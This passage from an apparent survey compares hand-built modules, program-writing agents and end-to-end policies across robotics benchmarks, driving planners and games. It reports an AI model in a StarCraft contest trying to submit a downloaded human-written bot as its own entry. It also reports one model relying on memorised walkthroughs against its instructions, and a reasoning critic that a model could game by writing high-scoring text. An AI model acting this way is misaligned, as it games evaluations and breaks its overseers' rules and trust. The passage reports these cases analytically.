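A stricter check that required the object to be within arm's reach exposed 12 more bad handoffs, prompted 25 more navigation attempts, and made the task of turning on a radio succeed. But most failures still came from skills that didn't work from where they started, which a better check can't fix. The numbers are small. A single annotator scored progress against one reference plan and gave no credit for other valid plans, so 19.5% is probably somewhat too low.

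A more direct remedy is to train each skill on the previous skill's results. Nouri and colleagues ran each finished skill 500 times in simulation, saved the complete state whenever it succeeded, and started the next skill's training from those states. But a real robot can't restore a saved state, and replacing one skill may require retraining the next.

### Text between models

The agent that called those skills passed its instructions in words. Text between two models is an interface, so it too can leak, mislead or omit what the next component needs.

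In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for building advanced AI from many components that each perform a bounded task. He calls this approach Comprehensive AI Services and proposes that the components could together provide general capability without a single agent that does everything. He expects the components to stay opaque, especially when developers train them end to end, but argues that people can control the whole system by restricting the information and resources that cross component boundaries.

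SafeHarness is a small example of a readable interface, since it puts a check around a language model and a VLA whose internals nobody can read. The bottleneck experiments suggest that a boundary may let through much more information than its label implies, so anyone who relies on one to restrict information needs to measure what crosses it.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building AI systems from steps that people can understand and training them with feedback on each step, instead of optimising the whole system for its final result. They argued that this would make AI useful for tasks whose results are slow or hard to judge, and would reduce the incentive to game a final score. Step-by-step feedback can also make learning easier, as it did for the even-or-odd network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

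Step-by-step supervision has two limits for robots. First, someone has to know what a good step looks like, and nobody can grade a force correction that a robot makes 100 times a second. Second, it ties the system to the steps people chose, which may not be the best ones. A honeybee, for example, lands without working out where its target is, a step that a designer might have included.

Step-by-step supervision also covers only the steps a model writes down, and the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

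Readable plans matter most where nobody can write an exact rule. Code can check that a route stays 12 cm from a bottle without access to the model's reasoning. But "don't cover up a mistake" applies to too many possible actions to check this way, so a monitor relies much more on what the model writes about its plans.

### Training for performance without losing honesty

Training a model to act better doesn't reliably improve its stated reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The later version often predicted better paths even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

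Training a model to drive can even damage its understanding of the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked driving models which objects were influencing the car and what would happen if something changed. They scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models with the same language backbone. Across models, better answers were not associated with more accurate paths.

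Limiting an interface to its named features can reduce accuracy slightly or substantially, depending on how much of the relevant information those features cover. With all ten features, the independently trained X-ray networks had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the joint ones. The loss is much larger when important features are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested networks that identified bird species using only 22 named features. An independently trained network was right 47.6% of the time, while one with an additional 500 unlabelled numbers was right 73.3% of the time.

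Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such a leak can be harmless if the network still uses the named features properly. To encourage this, the training loss penalized wrong answers given after someone had filled in the correct features. With the penalty, an average of 4.3 of this network's five most important inputs for each species matched those of the independent network, compared with 2.0 without it. Correcting a named feature also still improved the answer. Waymo's design similarly pairs a readable list of objects with unreadable embeddings. Engineers get only a partial explanation from such a design, but they know which part they can't read. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that corrections may work less well when conditions change, which is when a robot is most likely to need them.

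Another option is to reward faithful reasoning directly. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to judge whether the reasoning fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the path carries out the stated decision, then used its scores as an extra reward. Their model scored 18% higher on faithfulness than one trained only to reduce path error and 4% higher than one trained to match its actions to its text, while its driving stayed competitive. It was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare situations created by editing images.

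The weakness is that the critic judges only whether a model's reasoning is consistent with its path. Reasoning that determines the path will be consistent with it, but as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also write consistent reasoning and compute the path in some other way. More training against the critic could teach a model only to write text that scores well. A team could guard against this by using the edited-text test of Manalu and colleagues only for evaluation. If the critic's scores rise while changes to the text still barely move the car, the model has learned to write higher-scoring text without relying on it to choose the path.

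## Which approach copes better with new places, objects and goals

Robots usually train in one setting and then work in another. The kitchen may be unfamiliar, the mug may be somewhere it never was in the demonstrations, or the owner may ask for a task nobody recorded. Different systems have trouble with different kinds of change, and many published comparisons cover only one or two kinds.

### Three ways to find a couch

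*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares three systems on the same wheeled robot in six homes that were new to all three systems. The robot had to find an object, such as a couch, toilet or potted plant, and stop within a metre of it, in at most 500 steps and with no more than 20 collisions.

Two of the systems used a depth camera to build an overhead map of the home, and a learned network marked the objects it recognised on the map. Ordinary code then planned the route. They differed only in how they explored. The scripted explorer drove to the nearest area it hadn't seen, while the modular learned one used a trained network to pick a promising area from the map. The end-to-end system had no map and turned images directly into commands such as "forward 25 cm".

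| System | Success in simulated homes | Success in real homes (60 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted exploration | 78% | 80% |
| Modular, learned exploration | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end network's worse performance in real homes to its training on simulated images, which don't look like real rooms. The mapping systems' explorer and planner used a map that leaves out lighting and wall colours, so much of the simulator's visual inaccuracy didn't affect them. The team could also give these systems an object recogniser trained on real photographs without retraining anything else. Both mapping systems did better in real homes than in simulation, where flaws in the 3D scans had caused many of their failures. Their remaining errors came mostly from the depth camera, which gives false readings on mirrors and television screens.

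The fall from 77% to 23% is exaggerated, though, because the two numbers belong to different versions of the end-to-end system. The team had first tried four versions, each adding one change to the version before, with ten attempts each in a single real home:

| Version of the end-to-end system | Simulated benchmark | One real home |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated camera settings and object recogniser | 77% | 0% |
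| The real robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% |
| Object recogniser trained on real images | 61% | 10% |
| Imitation learning only, without reinforcement learning | 48% | 30% |

The team tested the last version in all six homes, so that version's success rate fell from 48% to 23%, still far below the other two systems. Ten attempts are too few to rank the versions with confidence, but choosing by simulation score would have picked one that never found its target. The gap between the two mapping systems is only six attempts out of 60, which could be luck, and both succeeded nine times out of ten in the home where the team tested the four versions.

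Later end-to-end navigators coped better with real images. In 2023, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained one called SPOC to copy shortest routes through about 200,000 computer-generated houses, altering the images heavily during training. It worked in real rooms without real-world training. The 23% therefore probably reflects the simulators and training data of 2022 as much as the end-to-end approach.

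### Driving by rules

Learned planners also lost to a mostly rule-based planner in a 2023 driving competition on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded human driving. The competition tested planning without perception, because the planners received the positions of other road users. The winning planner, from a University of Tübingen team that included Daniel Dauner, used a standard car-following formula to generate 15 candidate paths along the lane. It simulated each path a few seconds ahead and chose the one that scored best on safety, progress and comfort. A small network adjusted only the later part of the path, which had little effect on the driving.

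Many of the learned planners were better at predicting what the recorded human did next, but this was a poor guide to how well they drove when their mistakes had consequences. In 2024 a learned planner, PLUTO, narrowly beat the winner on nuPlan with the help of a rule-based check on its final path.

Most of nuPlan is ordinary traffic, which suits rule-based planners. A harder test called interPlan added rare situations such as construction zones and crash sites, and neither rule-based nor learned planners could drive through them safely. The Tübingen planner, for example, had no rule for changing lanes to get around an obstacle. The planner that did best used a language model to choose the manoeuvre and rules to carry it out.

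### Asked for one task and graded on another

LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects moved so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. A policy can score over 90% by repeating memorised movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal, or the surroundings. The three policies tested mostly coped with new looks and new wording, but success dropped to almost zero when the goal changed. When the objects swapped places, two of the policies also scored about zero, while π0.5 succeeded 8% to 38% of the time, depending on the group of tasks.

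The near-zero scores for changed goals became standard evidence that programs generalise better than end-to-end policies, but *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a fault in the released test code. The code takes the instruction from the name of the task's file, which stays the same when the goal is changed. A policy might receive "put the bowl on the plate" while the simulator checks whether the bowl is on the stove, so even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would score about zero.

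Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the right instructions. The table compares their results with the published ones on the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Task group, with goals changed | π0.5, old instruction | π0.5, right instruction | X-VLA, old instruction | X-VLA, right instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 60.6% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Object | 1% | 25.2% | 8% | 0% |
| Goal | 0% | 24.2% | 9% | 9.2% |
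| Long | 1% | 11.2% | 10% | 9.8% |

The correction helps π0.5 a lot but X-VLA hardly at all, so X-VLA does seem to perform poorly on new goals. Some of π0.5's gain may come from a difference in training, because Wang and colleagues used a copy they had trained themselves. On the Spatial tasks with swapped positions, where the fault has no effect, their copy scored 63.6%, compared with the published 20%.

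Programs still do better on new goals, but by less than people thought. Over the first three groups, the corrected π0.5 averages 37%. According to Li and colleagues, CaP-X's agent reached 16% on the same kind of change and ASPIRE reached 67% with Claude Opus 4.6. Encore, which writes one program per task and then freezes it, reached 96%. A good part of the programs' lead seems to come from practice. ASPIRE had practised on the changed tasks, in scenes other than the test scenes, and π0.5 had not. *RHO* (2026) describes a program-writing system that developed its code only on the original tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues give its group averages on changed goals as 37% to 62%, compared with 24% to 61% for the corrected π0.5 on the first three groups.

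The same fault affects other papers, such as *RAPID* (2026), which compares its programs with policy scores copied from the original LIBERO-PRO results. The fault also undermines the finding that policies cope well with reworded instructions, because those instructions never reached the policies either. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that policies tend to ignore their instructions altogether, so they may cope with rewording only because they don't use the instructions.

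Simulated tests often have faults. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) reports a September 2026 audit that found 22 bugs and four design limitations in robot manipulation benchmarks. Some objects had unrealistic masses, some tasks counted as successes without a grasp, and one test required a particular bottle orientation that the instruction didn't mention. Such errors can favour either approach. A policy may have learned the hidden requirement from demonstrations that passed the test, while an agent given only the instruction can't know about it. But an agent that tries many programs is more likely to find a loophole by chance.

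### Moving the objects

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* also compares RAX with learned policies on familiar and unfamiliar positions. RAX's agent had up to 20 practice episodes per LIBERO task before it submitted its program, while the learned policies had trained on 50 demonstrations per task. VPP2 is a world-action model, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change.

| System | Familiar layouts | Objects swapped |
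|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 98.8% | 42.3% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% |
| RAX, no practice on swapped layouts | 98.5% | 76.0% |
| RAX, up to 5 practice episodes on swapped layouts | 98.5% | 84.4% |

RAX's programs locate every object in each episode and calculate the movement from its measured position, so a swap changes the numbers but leaves the code valid. Success on long tasks still fell from 96% to 51%. The comparison also favours RAX in some ways. RAX had depth cameras, which policies of this kind usually lack, and the policies' scores came from other sources rather than from tests under the same conditions.

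Success rates differed sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. In *RHO*'s per-task results for swapped positions, π0.5 put the cream cheese in the bowl and the wine bottle on the cabinet in 98% of trials, but never put the bowl on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. RHO's programs succeeded at least 98% of the time on all three bowl tasks but only 10% of the time with the cream cheese. π0.5 had probably memorised a few movements that still worked after the swap, while the programs' failures depended on the particular object.

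A policy can also fail when it knows exactly where the object is. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a policy with a separate component that marks the target. Its success dropped by 21.3 points, to 67.3%, when the layout changed, even though an oracle, a source that is always right, marked the target's position. The part that moves the arm had not learned to reach well into new places, which a scripted arm can do easily.

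Policies can do better than programs when the changes are smaller. GemBench is a simulated benchmark with several levels of novelty, the first of which keeps the training tasks and mainly varies where the objects stand. Li and colleagues report that an end-to-end policy succeeded 94.3% of the time on this level, while a related system that added a language-model planner and a separate object finder reached 68.7%. On new long tasks, the policy succeeded 0.3% of the time and the system with the planner 17.4%. That system also used a modified motion policy, so its gain on long tasks can't be attributed to the planner alone. The placements on GemBench's first level are probably closer to the demonstrations than LIBERO-PRO's swaps, and a policy can fill in small gaps between recorded positions more easily than it can reach for a bowl far from any of them.

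Policies are also becoming more robust. In 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* found that modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting pose, could cut success from 95% to below 30%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.8% on standard LIBERO and, with no extra training on the variants, 80.0% across all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. The 80.0% is an average over easy and hard variants, so it isn't comparable with the worst case of below 30%, but it shows that a good policy can now handle many small changes.

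### When the hard part is choosing the object

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GEOMIND*, tested a different kind of difficulty. Their simulated tables often hold blocks that look almost identical, and the robot has to pick the right one by its position, such as the second from the left, or keep track of one while the blocks move around. They ran 48 episodes of each of 20 tasks:

| System | Average success |
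|---|---|
| Two modular systems, with three language models each | 4.0–16.9% |
| Six learned policies | 11.3–26.4% |
| Scripted controller given the true target | 99.3% |

In the modular systems, a vision-language model picks out the targets and scripted code then moves the arm. The last row shows that scripted movement was good enough for nearly every task, so these systems probably failed mainly at choosing where to go. The learned policies partly shared this problem. Naming the target for π0.5 and marking it in the image raised its success rate from 11.3% to 39.2%. The many remaining failures must have another cause, such as the movement itself.

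The policies had no training on GEOMIND's tasks, so a team that collected demonstrations would probably get higher scores. The modular systems may also be unrepresentative. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with the same code, success ranged from 4.0% to 16.9% depending on the model. The agents that do well on LIBERO-PRO use newer models and can repair a program after it fails.

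### Programs that call a learned policy

If programs are better at working out the target and policies are better at fiddly contact, a hybrid should gain from both. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model six scripted primitives, such as moving the arm and opening the gripper, and one learned primitive, a frozen copy of π0.5. The model uses the scripted primitives to bring the gripper near the target, calls the policy for the grasp, and checks the result. If the gripper is empty, it repositions the arm and tries again.

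The model practises each task in one scene before the test and saves the sequence of calls that worked. It replaces the coordinates in that sequence with instructions to look for the object, so the sequence can also work when things have moved. The table shows average success over LIBERO-PRO's changed goals and positions:

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 50.0% |
| Harness VLA, Codex as planner | 72.1% |
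| Harness VLA, Claude Code as planner | 82.4% |
| Harness VLA, GPT-6 Astra as planner | 92.6% |
| Chu and colleagues' coding agent, no learned policy | 87.0% |

The same frozen policy does much better inside the program. The comparison with the pure coding agent is closer and depends on the planner. The two also weren't tested under matched conditions, because the hybrid had practised first and Chu's agent writes fresh code for each trial. Zhang and colleagues report a headline lead of 38.6 points over an earlier agent called RATs, but that figure compares Harness VLA's average over eight settings with RATs' average over six. Li and colleagues calculated that Harness VLA leads by about 44 points on the six shared settings, so the headline figure understates its advantage.

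Zhang and colleagues also tested the hybrid on the Goal tasks without its saved notes. Removing the notes lowered its success rate from 87% to 79% when the goal changed, and from 87% to 31% when positions were swapped. A language model can apparently work out a new goal from the instruction, but it needs practice to learn how to approach each object for a successful grasp.

In two comparisons that Li and colleagues describe, one model worked with and without a policy to call:

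- On 60 matched episodes of SO-101 Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 40 times by writing code and 51 times when the code left grasping to a VLA. The VLA alone succeeded 32 times.
- On 510 episodes of EBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 46.7% of the time alone, and 53.0% or 56.0% depending on which learned policy it could call. The best policy trained for the benchmark reached 55.3% by itself.

A program can't add a skill that its policy lacks. RoboDuo lets a policy try the whole task once, checks the result, and hands any unfinished steps to another policy trained on short skills. This raised average success on LIBERO-PRO from 32% to 39% with π0.5, but only from 5.0% to 5.7% with X-VLA, which could do little on the changed tasks. New combinations of steps also remain hard. On kitchen tasks that combined steps in ways the policy hadn't trained on, Harness VLA succeeded about 14% of the time, compared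 with 5% for the policy it used.

### Which kind of change favours which approach

Jena and colleagues compared families of robot-learning methods on six criteria, and Li and colleagues report that none did well on all six. In Li and colleagues' view, programs adapt more easily to a new goal, a new order of steps or a new rule, while learned policies handle variation in images and movement as long as it resembles their training data. Moved objects fall between these two cases. The results above fit this, since programs do better when an object is far from its position in the demonstrations, provided they can find it.

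*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) puts 44 systems and 212 test cases from four simulated benchmarks on one scale, using systems that ran on more than one benchmark to link them. In its model, the odds of success are the system's capability divided by the task's difficulty, so a system whose capability is twice the task's difficulty succeeds two times out of three. Three language-model agents scored 12 points higher than predicted on open-ended tasks and 4 higher on tasks that need memory, but 7 lower on precise tasks and 9 lower on long ones. The other systems were within a point of the prediction in every category.

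GemBench's planner did better than the policy on long tasks, but these agents did worse than expected. This is probably because the GemBench tasks were new combinations, whereas the policies on RoboDojo, the benchmark the agents ran on, had trained on demonstrations. A long task tests generalisation only if the sequence is new. Three agents on one benchmark are too few to be sure.

Yang and colleagues found that the best policies have nearly reached the ceiling on all four benchmarks except RoboDojo. The tie between RAX and VPP2 on familiar layouts is therefore almost meaningless, since neither had room to pull ahead. Both sides are also improving quickly. The best policy's score on RoboDojo doubled from 21% to 42% in four months, and GPT-6 Astra ranked sixth of the 44, while GPT-5.5, which is five months older and used the same harness, ranked 39th. ASPIRE's success on one LIBERO-PRO group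 with swapped positions ranged from 15% to 99% across 12 language models. Many LIBERO-PRO tables compare a current agent with a policy from early 2025, so their results reflect release dates as much as differences between the two approaches.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the changes that should favor policies. Li and colleagues found that the published comparisons of programs and policies on LIBERO-PRO cover only new positions and new goals. Embodied Skill Bench also changed the objects and the wording for its agents, but it didn't run a policy alone for comparison. Li and colleagues expect programs to lose much of their lead when only the objects change, and hybrids to gain most when a new goal comes with difficult contact. Neither prediction has been properly tested. A proper test would give both sides the same cameras and the same number of practice episodes on the changed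 tasks, and would also vary the lighting and background.

Unlike the study by Gervet and colleagues, none of these newer comparisons tested every system in the same unfamiliar homes. Doing that for a current VLA, a program-writing agent and a hybrid would take about 45 hours of robot time, as the original study did.

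## Games and computer use, where practice is cheap

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A robot arm that needs 30 seconds per attempt would take more than four and a half years to make as many attempts, not counting the time to reset the scene. Scripts disappeared from Go but lasted longer in several other games, which suggests that scarce robot data are not the only reason scripts help.

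### Go with less and less built in

DeepMind removed hand-built knowledge from its Go programs step by step:

| Program | What the designers removed | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | human games, hand-designed board features, quick simulated games guided by hand-made patterns, the board's symmetry, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | human games, hand-designed features, the quick simulated games | the board's symmetry, the rules |
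| AlphaZero (2017) | the board's symmetry | the rules |
| MuZero (2019) | the rules, when looking ahead | the legal moves in the current position, the final result |

AlphaGo's hand-designed features included the number of empty points next to a group of stones. Play did not get worse as later programs dropped this kind of built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. MuZero also learned to play 57 Atari games without being given the rules. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all kept a hand-written tree search, which fits Sutton's argument, since he counts search among the general methods.

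Go programs have been stronger than any human since 2017, but unlimited practice against themselves leaves gaps in their play. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a strong open program, with a strategy that had rarely come up in self-play training.

### Dota 2 with a few scripts left in

OpenAI Five controlled a team of five heroes in Dota 2, a battle game that calls for about 20,000 decisions per match. By OpenAI's count, it played against itself for about 45,000 years' worth of games over ten months, nearly half of the 100,000 years that Goldberg says robots lack. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its developers still wrote scripts to choose the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and where the courier that delivers items went. They also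 wrote a reward that gave credit for things like collecting resources, not only for winning.

Five didn't learn from raw perception either. It received about 16,000 numbers per decision directly from the game, because drawing the screen for every training game would have taken many times more computing power. The hand-built parts therefore saved computing power and engineering time in a project that had plenty of data.

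In April 2019 Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned. Berner and colleagues believed that Five would eventually play better without the scripts, but it was superhuman before they had removed them. They ended the training run nine days after the match with OG, when Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

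The team did replace one script during training, the one for Buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When the network took over this decision in all training games at once, it made worse choices than the script had. The rest of the policy then adapted to games in which everyone misused Buyback, and overall skill dropped. So the team introduced the learned version in a small share of training games and gradually raised the share to 100%. If the skill rating fell, they went back and tried a slower increase.

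A robotics team that swaps in a new grasping module could run into the same trouble. OpenAI Five could adjust in simulated games, but a robot learning on physical objects would drop mugs while it adjusted.

### Games where practice was not enough

NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game and ends at the character's first death. It runs quickly on ordinary computers, so practice takes little computing power. In a 2021 contest, teams could enter a trained agent or a hand-written bot. *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), reports that the scripted bots' median score was more than four times that of the learned agents. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) adds that no entry came close to winning the game.

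The best bot, AutoAscend, was a collection of strategies written by people. Each strategy covers one kind of behaviour, and the bot picks among them by priority, according to *LuckyMera* (2023). For example, healing might outrank fighting, which might outrank exploring. Its programmers in effect supplied the long-term plan that a learner would otherwise have to find by chance over a very long horizon.

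Piterbarg and colleagues then used the winner to bootstrap learned agents. They extended its code to record which strategy was active at each moment, generated a large set of demonstrations, and trained networks that also chose between strategies. Without further reinforcement learning, the networks' median score was 127% above that of earlier fully neural agents, and with it the gain was 25%. They still fell short of the best scripted bots, even though the script could generate as many demonstrations as the researchers wanted, and making the networks bigger didn't close the gap.

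Minecraft adds a different difficulty, because nobody can write a reward for some of the tasks people want done in it. The BASALT contest set four such tasks, including building a house in a village, and human judges compared the results. The winning team of 2021 combined learned modules with engineered ones to avoid the large amount of human data that learning from feedback would otherwise need, according to its paper, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021). Minecraft is cheap to run, but human judgement costs about as much as it would for a robot.

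A year later, OpenAI removed the engineered modules by finding more human data. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe four steps:

1. They recorded a small amount of play along with the keys and mouse movements.
2. They trained a model to infer those inputs from the video.
3. They used that model to label a huge collection of online Minecraft videos.
4. They trained a policy to copy the labelled play, then improved it with demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

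The policy received screen images and sent keyboard and mouse commands 20 times a second. It was the first to craft diamond tools, which can take a skilled person more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning from scratch had failed on tasks this hard, so human video filled the role that hand-written code had filled in AutoAscend. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 BASALT contest, which was also about fine-tuning large pretrained models with human feedback. DreamerV3, a DeepMind system, later collected diamonds with no human data, though in a version of the game where blocks break faster.

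Hand-written bots still set a standard in StarCraft. On the site StarSkirmish, language models get an hour to write a bot, and the bots then play each other. Kicevski (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that in October 2026 GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Claude Opus 5.5 and a bot written by a person. It downloaded Stardust, which the site's creator called the top-rated human-written bot, and tried to enter that instead. The creator then undid the change. Astra's choice suggests that Stardust was still better than what a strong model could write in an hour.

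### Pokémon with and without a map

The Pokémon adventure games were the best-known test of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026. Players can take their time and recover from mistakes, but the games require thousands of decisions. The models' vision was the first obstacle. *Research Notes*, an essay on running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, calls it "Really Bad". Developers therefore added helpers such as maps, path-finders and text read from the game's memory.

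With helpers of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to get near the third of the game's eight gyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3. The games, helpers and definitions of a step differed, so nobody could tell how much of each result came from the model.

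In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running five models in the same harness, which included a path-finder and specialised sub-agents for battles and puzzles. The models had to reach and defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, taking about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for average human players and 18 minutes for the best human speedrunner. In the accompanying competition, no model made real progress without an elaborate harness. One of the competition's new methods, Scripted Policy Distillation, trained networks from scripts.

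In Pokémon battles, which last 20 to 100 turns, specialised programs trained on millions of games beat the language models. The strongest specialised programs were competitive with top human players.

Models soon needed the helpers less. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. OpenAI made the same claim about GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

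The blogger qingze tested Anthropic's claim. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5* describes a harness of about 800 lines that gave the model one screenshot per turn, its own notes and eight buttons. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40.

The logs also showed that FireRed was easy because the model had memorised parts of the game. It wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game mentioned it, although its instructions told it not to rely on memorised knowledge. The model's notes on Pokémon Crystal were much vaguer, and the same harness failed to get past one early route there in three attempts. One run of each game is thin evidence, but it suggests that a memorised copy of a published walkthrough can substitute for a map. The harness no longer included a path-finder, but the model already contained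 part of the information the path-finder had supplied.

Models can also cope with games they can't have memorised. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, designed so that memorised walkthroughs don't help. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The standard harness gives a model the game and lets it keep notes. An adapted setup, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long histories.

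| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which puts the average human tester at about 48%. The second comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the third row's scores, which are from November, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

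OpenAI found that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. Unlike a Pokémon path-finder, the adapted setup contains no knowledge of any game. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapted setup and $26,000 without it.

A harness written for particular games can fail on others. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in spring 2026 that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

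Strong models now write that kind of help themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it wrote board parsers, planners and search programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a maze solver, then added code for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Small models gain from code too. The first milestone prize in the 2026 contest went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which made the model, later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

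So the best ARC-AGI-3 play still uses scripts, but people no longer write them in advance. A script that takes a few thousand tokens to write and fits one game exactly doesn't need to transfer to the next.

### Clicking on a screen or calling an interface

An agent can use office software by reading screenshots, moving the mouse and typing, as a person does, or by calling an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the program's developers publish. An API call is much like a robot primitive, and a screenshot is closer to raw perception.

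Agents built on weaker models did clearly better by calling APIs than by browsing. Song and colleagues found this in *Beyond Browsing* (2024), where they tested agents on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites. Agents that could do both succeeded 38.9% of the time, at least 24 percentage points more than agents that only browsed.

Screen use has improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Neither result includes a comparison with an agent that used APIs for the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the old gap remains. I expect APIs to remain faster wherever they exist, because one call can replace dozens of clicks, each of which needs a new screenshot and decision.

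The argument for working from the screen is that it covers more applications. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, notes that Astra doesn't need developers to build a separate integration for each one. An integration is worth building only if people use it often enough. If it costs $6,000 and saves $3 per task compared with clicking, it pays for itself after 2,000 tasks. A payroll department could reach that number in months, but an integration for a supplier's website that someone visits twice a year would never pay for itself.

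Like any hand-chosen interface, an API offers only what its developers thought to include, so a warning banner on the page may be missing from the data. But a call to "pay invoice 4417" can't land on the wrong button, and ordinary code can check the amount first. An agent with both can use the API for the frequent and risky steps and the screen for the rest, much as Harness VLA uses scripted movement until the grasp gets difficult.

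### What carries over to physical machines

Using memory and writing small tools for the task at hand should both carry over to robots. ASPIRE's notes and traces already do something similar for robot arms. Gradually replacing a script, as with Buyback, should also work on a robot if the team has a good enough simulator for the part it is replacing.

Some advantages of games don't carry over to robots. Pokémon waits for each decision, so qingze's run could take about 12 seconds per turn, or 6 hours 45 minutes for 2,000 turns, but a robot has to react quickly when a mug slips. Robots also lack a game's exact scores and easy restarts. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so an action that worked once will work again in the same position. A gripper that closes twice on the same mug may hold it only once. Computer use lies in between, since an agent can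 restore a test machine after a mistake but can't take back a payment or an email.

Robot companies have found much the same split. *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (第一财经, 2026), a Chinese business news report from late November, describes several that had tried GPT-6 Astra on their own robots. They broadly agreed that it understands tasks and plans long ones well, but that it is slow, uses many tokens and can't yet do fine manipulation. Several are building harnesses in which a general model plans, a learned policy turns the plan into movements, and a fast controller keeps the movements accurate and safe. Wang Hao, a co-founder of X Square Robot, one of these companies, expects the work to take a long time and doesn't expect general models to solve robotics all at once.

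GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that robotics is "quickly falling to the bitter lesson".

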